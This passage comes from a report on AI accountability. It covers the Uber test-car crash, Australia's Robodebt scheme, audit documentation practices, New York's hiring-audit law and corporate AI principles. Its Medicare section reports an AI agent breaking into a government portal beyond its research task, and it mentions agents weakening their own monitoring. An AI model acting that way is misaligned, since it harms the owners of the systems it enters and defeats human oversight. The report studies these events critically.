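This partly fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Vasquez had no say in the one-second delay or in the decision to leave her alone in the car. But she was streaming a television show when her job was to watch the road, so she bore some of the blame. Prosecuting only her is harder to justify. More data from the car would not have changed this, because investigators already knew about Uber's part in the crash. The best account of what happened is the NTSB's report, but American law bars the use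 of such reports in lawsuits for damages, since the board's job is to prevent future accidents rather than to hold anyone responsible.

### A rule that anyone could read

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation, not a learned system, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The government divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight, but entitlement to benefits depended on what they had actually earned in each fortnight.

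In an example with simplified figures, a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income, so she receives a benefit of $550 each fortnight. She then finds a job, earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year, and no longer receives the benefit. Under the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100.

| | What really happened | What the calculation assumed |
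| --- | --- | --- |
| Income in each benefit fortnight | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $550 | $550 − 0.5 × $900 = $100 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the government asks her to pay $5,850 unless she can prove what she earned each fortnight. Many people had to look for payslips several years old.

Finding the mistake takes only basic arithmetic, and officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that debts based on averaging would not be consistent with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, and his decisions were not published, so the scheme continued and other recipients could not learn from them. The government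 did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

A complete explanation of Robodebt's computation was available throughout. Evidence of how the scheme was developed and who approved it was plentiful, but spread across emails, draft advice and cabinet papers. It took a royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, to put it together. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

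The consequences came slowly, and taxpayers bore most of them. The government paid A$112 million in compensation in a class action and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The service could not penalise those who had already left. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

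This is strong evidence that understanding a system does not by itself produce accountability. Understanding was still of some use. Carney could explain what was wrong because the rule was simple, and the same bias in a learned model would have been harder for him to explain. But the recipients lacked an authority that would act on the mistake once somebody had shown it. A law limited to learned systems would not have given them one. Robodebt, like the bank's three-line rule, would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act.

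### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, where it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created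 a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

The delays came from both sides:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
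| 11 September | Its cybersecurity staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI's operating records were good enough to reconstruct the agent's actions weeks later. But the company found the breach only in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the evidence went unnoticed for up to 54 days. OpenAI has since put far more effort into reviewing its data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), in early October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on having AI models help to review about 50 petabytes, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Agents have also sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the log and the programs that read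 it need to be inaccessible to them.

The government was in a worse position because everything it learned at first depended on OpenAI, which had caused the harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner. His reason is understandable for a delay of a few days, but OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach, and then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public.

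OpenAI was clearly the responsible organisation, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the unauthorised access and its response. There is much less public evidence about who inside OpenAI allowed an agent without the usual safeguards to reach the open internet, or who decided to wait. Knowing the agent's task also does not explain why it treated breaking in as an acceptable way to carry it out.

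In Bovens's terms, OpenAI has explained its conduct to a forum that could judge it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of the first disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not lead officials to consider the wider implications early enough.

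Imposing consequences has been harder. OpenAI has promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local task force, but it chose these measures itself. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken any law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government accepted all the review's recommendations in November. One of them is to consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents within a fixed time. No such requirement exists yet, but both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome one.

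### The limits of famous cases

The three investigations differ most in which record was missing and who faced consequences:

| | Uber test car | Robodebt | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating record | Detailed to a fraction of a second | Debts on file, but often not people's fortnightly pay | Kept by OpenAI, unread for weeks |
| Development record | Main design choices known | Extensive, including legal warnings | Known only in outline |
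| Authority record | Operator known, safety management weak | Pieced together by a royal commission | Company known, individuals not |
| Explanation of the computation | Design rules explained, classifier's errors not | Complete | Steps known, reasons unclear |
| Consequences | Operator convicted, Uber settled privately | Compensation, findings against officials | Apology and voluntary measures |

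In each of these cases, something other than the lack of an explanation of the computation did most to protect those responsible. Prosecutors chose not to charge Uber, officials ignored warnings about Robodebt, and Australia had no rule requiring OpenAI to report promptly. These cases are not enough to conclude that explanations hardly matter and that legislators should concentrate on enforcement.

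Three cases can't support that conclusion, because the reasons they are famous also affect how much evidence is available. A death on a public road brings in federal investigators, and a test car carries far more recording equipment than most products. Robodebt harmed so many people that the government eventually had to open its files. No royal commission investigates when an applicant is refused a loan because of an opaque model. If nobody can explain the refusal, she may never learn that she has a case, so it won't appear in a comparison like this one. Harms that leave no usable record are missing for the same reason, as the Medicare breach nearly was.

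Researchers cannot tell from these cases how often systems fail, how often records lead to a remedy, or whether better records would have prevented any of the harm. To find out, they would need to study ordinary decisions as well as disasters. For example, they could draw a few hundred refused loans at random from several banks, try to reconstruct each decision, and count how many contained a mistake and how many of those the bank corrected.

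## Studies of organisations applying the principles

Most of the records an investigator might need come from ordinary office work, such as an engineer describing a dataset, a manager approving a release, or a supplier telling a customer what its model can't do. Researchers have studied this work by interviewing the people who do it, searching their code, and counting what their employers publish.

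### The documents and who writes them

A datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet records how the data were collected, whether the collection had an ethics review, and whether the data are about people. In the loan example, the datasheet would be the natural place to note that job histories came from an outside payroll database.

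A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, gives the finished model's intended uses, underlying assumptions and performance for different groups. The team that built the dataset or model normally writes these documents, and neither format requires the team to name who approved the system's use.

An impact assessment starts from the people a system could affect. Canada's federal government uses one to decide who has to approve an automated decision system. Officials answer a questionnaire, and the score places the system in one of four levels. The head of the department must approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at the fourth. The assessment therefore leads directly to an authority record.

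The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published worksheets in November 2021 to put the department's ethical principles into practice. Companies and officials complete separate worksheets for planning, development and deployment. In the planning worksheet, they define the task, set a baseline for judging the system's performance, consider possible harms, and decide how they would withdraw the system if it failed. In the development worksheet, they specify who may change the system and how it will be audited. These steps are much more specific than the "traceable" principle itself.

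### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, combined several of these documents into an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launch. They took methods from aviation, finance and medical devices, where American manufacturers must keep a "design history file" showing how they developed each product. The audit has five stages:

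| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | Who writes them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for and whom it could harm | Product requirements, statement of principles | Product team |
| | | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Auditors |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings | Auditors |
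| Artifact collection | Gather the development record and look for gaps | Datasheets, model cards | Product team |
| | | Checklist of what should exist | Auditors |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity | Auditors |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Plan for fixing problems | Auditors and engineers |
| | | Final report | Auditors |

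The list of failures comes from safety engineering, where analysts ask how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. At the bank, someone might ask what happens if the payroll database has the wrong starting date. The mapping stage also produces part of the authority record, namely what each person contributed and whom to ask later.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training data are 45 or younger, and one of the listed failures is that the model may not recognise autistic customers' expressions. The company could train a new version on more varied data and keep the feature off unless a customer opts in. The other predicts child abuse. A missed case could end in a child's death, and a false alarm could separate a family,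 so the company might cancel the project.

The auditors' findings inform management's decision whether to launch, but the process gives the auditors no veto. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and that their work can turn into reputation management.

Missing documents are another weakness. An auditor may have to ask the product team to write them afterwards, or write them herself. A late record is better than none, but an engineer explaining a choice two years later may give a better reason than the one they had at the time.

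### What gets lost in practice

For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, about how their work related to the government's AI principles. Several described losing track of a system when it passed to a client. One said that people using a model might not respect warnings about its data and assumptions, and that "you've got very little control over that". Another had built a system to make recommendations using criteria agreed with the client, who then decided on other criteria.

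The interviewees disagreed about what this meant for their own responsibility. One thought the creator of a technology was as responsible for what happened to it as the people who decided how to use it. Another said whether a system still worked in ten years was outside the developers' control and shouldn't concern them. The interviewees were volunteers from one agency, so the study can't show how common either view is. It does suggest that a good development record can fail to influence the person using the model to make decisions.

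Code shows what a program was written to do without relying on what people remember and choose to say in interviews. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They looked for calls to 20 software libraries that measure or improve privacy, fairness, explainability or security. Of the 5,733 calls they found, 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness.

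These percentages are only a rough guide to priorities, since one project can call the same library hundreds of times. The finding about logs matters more here. Projects commonly logged a model's accuracy, but not measures such as the difference in outcomes between groups, or the settings that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person. A team might therefore test its model for fairness, get an acceptable result and keep no record of it.

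Foalem and colleagues chose projects that showed some sign of considering responsible AI, so ordinary projects probably log less. Commercial code may be different, especially in banking, where regulators expect records. The researchers also proposed a list of measures to log and asked practitioners about it, but only 22 replied, 0.8% of those invited. The list includes SHAP values, but the researchers overlooked that logging these would preserve explanations that can be wrong.

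*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 professional AI auditors from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, newsrooms and charities. The study also classified 390 audit tools, counting software, checklists and written guidance. Nearly half helped people set or manage standards, and about 30% measured system performance. Only about a dozen gave auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, and two helped them communicate their results.

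Although written standards exist, one auditor asked, "What are we auditing for?" Others said that companies often left out details they needed, such as where data came from or which version of a model was running. Another interviewee said that access usually goes to people willing to praise the technology. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts, mostly in North America, and finished collecting tools in September 2023. Newer tools may have filled some of the gaps, but they cannot force companies to share their data.

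Staff inside a company may have the data and still lack influence. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development, and reported in 2023 that these workers struggled to get attention when other staff were preparing a launch. Company goals depended on metrics, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on to know whom to ask, and raising an objection could be a personal risk.

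Good figures on how many such people can stop a release are harder to find. In a survey the IAPP published in 2025, 77% of respondents said their organisation was working on AI governance, but that could mean anything from a committee that meets twice a year to a team with the power to delay a launch. The vacancies at the Pentagon's responsible AI office show that even an organisation with detailed worksheets may not have enough people to use them.

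### What companies publish

In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to see how thoroughly people fill them in. People most often completed the section on training, and least often those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A bank choosing a model needs to know its limitations and test results, so these are serious omissions. However, many models on the site are small experiments that nobody intends to sell.

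The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the major developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave IBM 95 points and both xAI and Midjourney 14. The average had fallen sharply:

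| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports to the researchers |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six |

Changes in method partly explain both the rise and the fall. In 2024, companies could earn points for information they disclosed for the first time in their reports. In 2025, the researchers replaced many of the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's page, says that they set a higher standard for several. The set of companies also changed. A drop of 17 points therefore doesn't mean that each company withdrew 17 pieces of information.

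Some companies stopped disclosing information, though. AI21 Labs reported its model's computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still ranked among the top three. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. They published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions. A model may do well on questions it has already seen without being able to answer new ones. The test results are therefore weaker evidence for anyone who follows Kroll's advice and judges a model by whether its makers validated it.

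Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest. The choice of supplier therefore greatly affects how much of the development record the bank with the mortgage chatbot can read. The index counts disclosures and doesn't measure whether the bank could use them to trace a particular answer.

### New York's hiring law

All of this disclosure was wholly or partly voluntary. But New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, makes disclosure compulsory. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

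In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because whether the law applies depends partly on how much weight each employer gives a tool's output, which outsiders can't see. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview and a test 30% each. If the employer cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the others to 35%, the law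 no longer applies, although the software is the same.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
- It notifies candidates by email or post.
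- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these cases are lawful and others are breaches, but the public can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

A larger search didn't remove the problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. Some employers had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so a candidate rejected the previous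 year could no longer find the relevant figures.

The audits that employers did publish showed few signs of possible discrimination. They report an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.80. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.80, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

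Employers have a reason not to publish bad audit results. The New York law doesn't require any particular ratio, but publishing a low one could help someone sue for discrimination. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits overall.

Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose that another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and that 10 of them advanced:

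| Who the 50 applicants were | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown, so left out | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All men | 60 of 150 | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 150 | 0.67 |

The published figure would be 0.80 in every case. Gerchick and colleagues show that the tools in real audits could often fall below the threshold once missing data are considered, but nobody knows who the missing applicants were. For tools that score candidates, the audits also compare how many people in each group score above the middle of the range of applicants. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would learn little from this comparison.

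City officials could have pressed employers for answers, but they made little use of the evidence already public. The state comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, examined the first two years of enforcement of the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

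The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and says it will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city has only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI.

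More enforcement will help only if officials can find out who uses a covered tool. A simple change would be to require every large employer to declare whether it uses automated tools in hiring and how much weight it gives them. A false declaration would then be a breach that an inspector could prove. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central archive of audits, which would keep old audits from disappearing.

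### Do principles ever stop a product?

Critics call corporate AI principles "ethics washing", meaning that companies publish them for good publicity and carry on as before. Evidence for this charge includes the ethics code that had no measurable effect on developers' choices, and the poor disclosure scores of companies that advertise their commitment to responsible AI. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar danger, "audit washing", where an internal audit gives false reassurance.

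Some companies have also changed or dropped products. In 2019 Axon, which makes body cameras for police, followed its ethics board's advice and decided not to sell facial recognition on them. In 2022 Microsoft revised its internal standard for responsible AI and withdrew a feature that was supposed to read people's emotions from their faces, partly because scientists don't agree on what counts as an emotion. Both companies gave up potential sales, so the decisions are hard to explain as publicity alone, though both also avoided bad publicity.

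Such restraint may last only as long as management wants it to. In 2022 Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser, even though most of its ethics board had voted against a limited trial. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. By December 2025 police in the Canadian city of Edmonton were testing Axon cameras with facial recognition. In 2018, after its staff protested about a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed the promise from its principles in February 2025.

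These cases don't show how often principles make a difference. Companies announce some of the products they give up, but ideas that internal reviewers reject at the planning stage usually leave no public record. To find out, researchers would need access to a company's reviews, including those where the reviewer objected and the product went ahead anyway.

The effect of outside pressure is easier to measure. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's software misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, Microsoft's error rate for this group had fallen to 1.5%, and the other two companies in the original study had also improved. Amazon, which had not been in that study, misclassified 31%. Because there is no earlier figure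 for Amazon, the results don't prove that being named caused the improvement, but they are better evidence than most companies offer for the effect of their principles.
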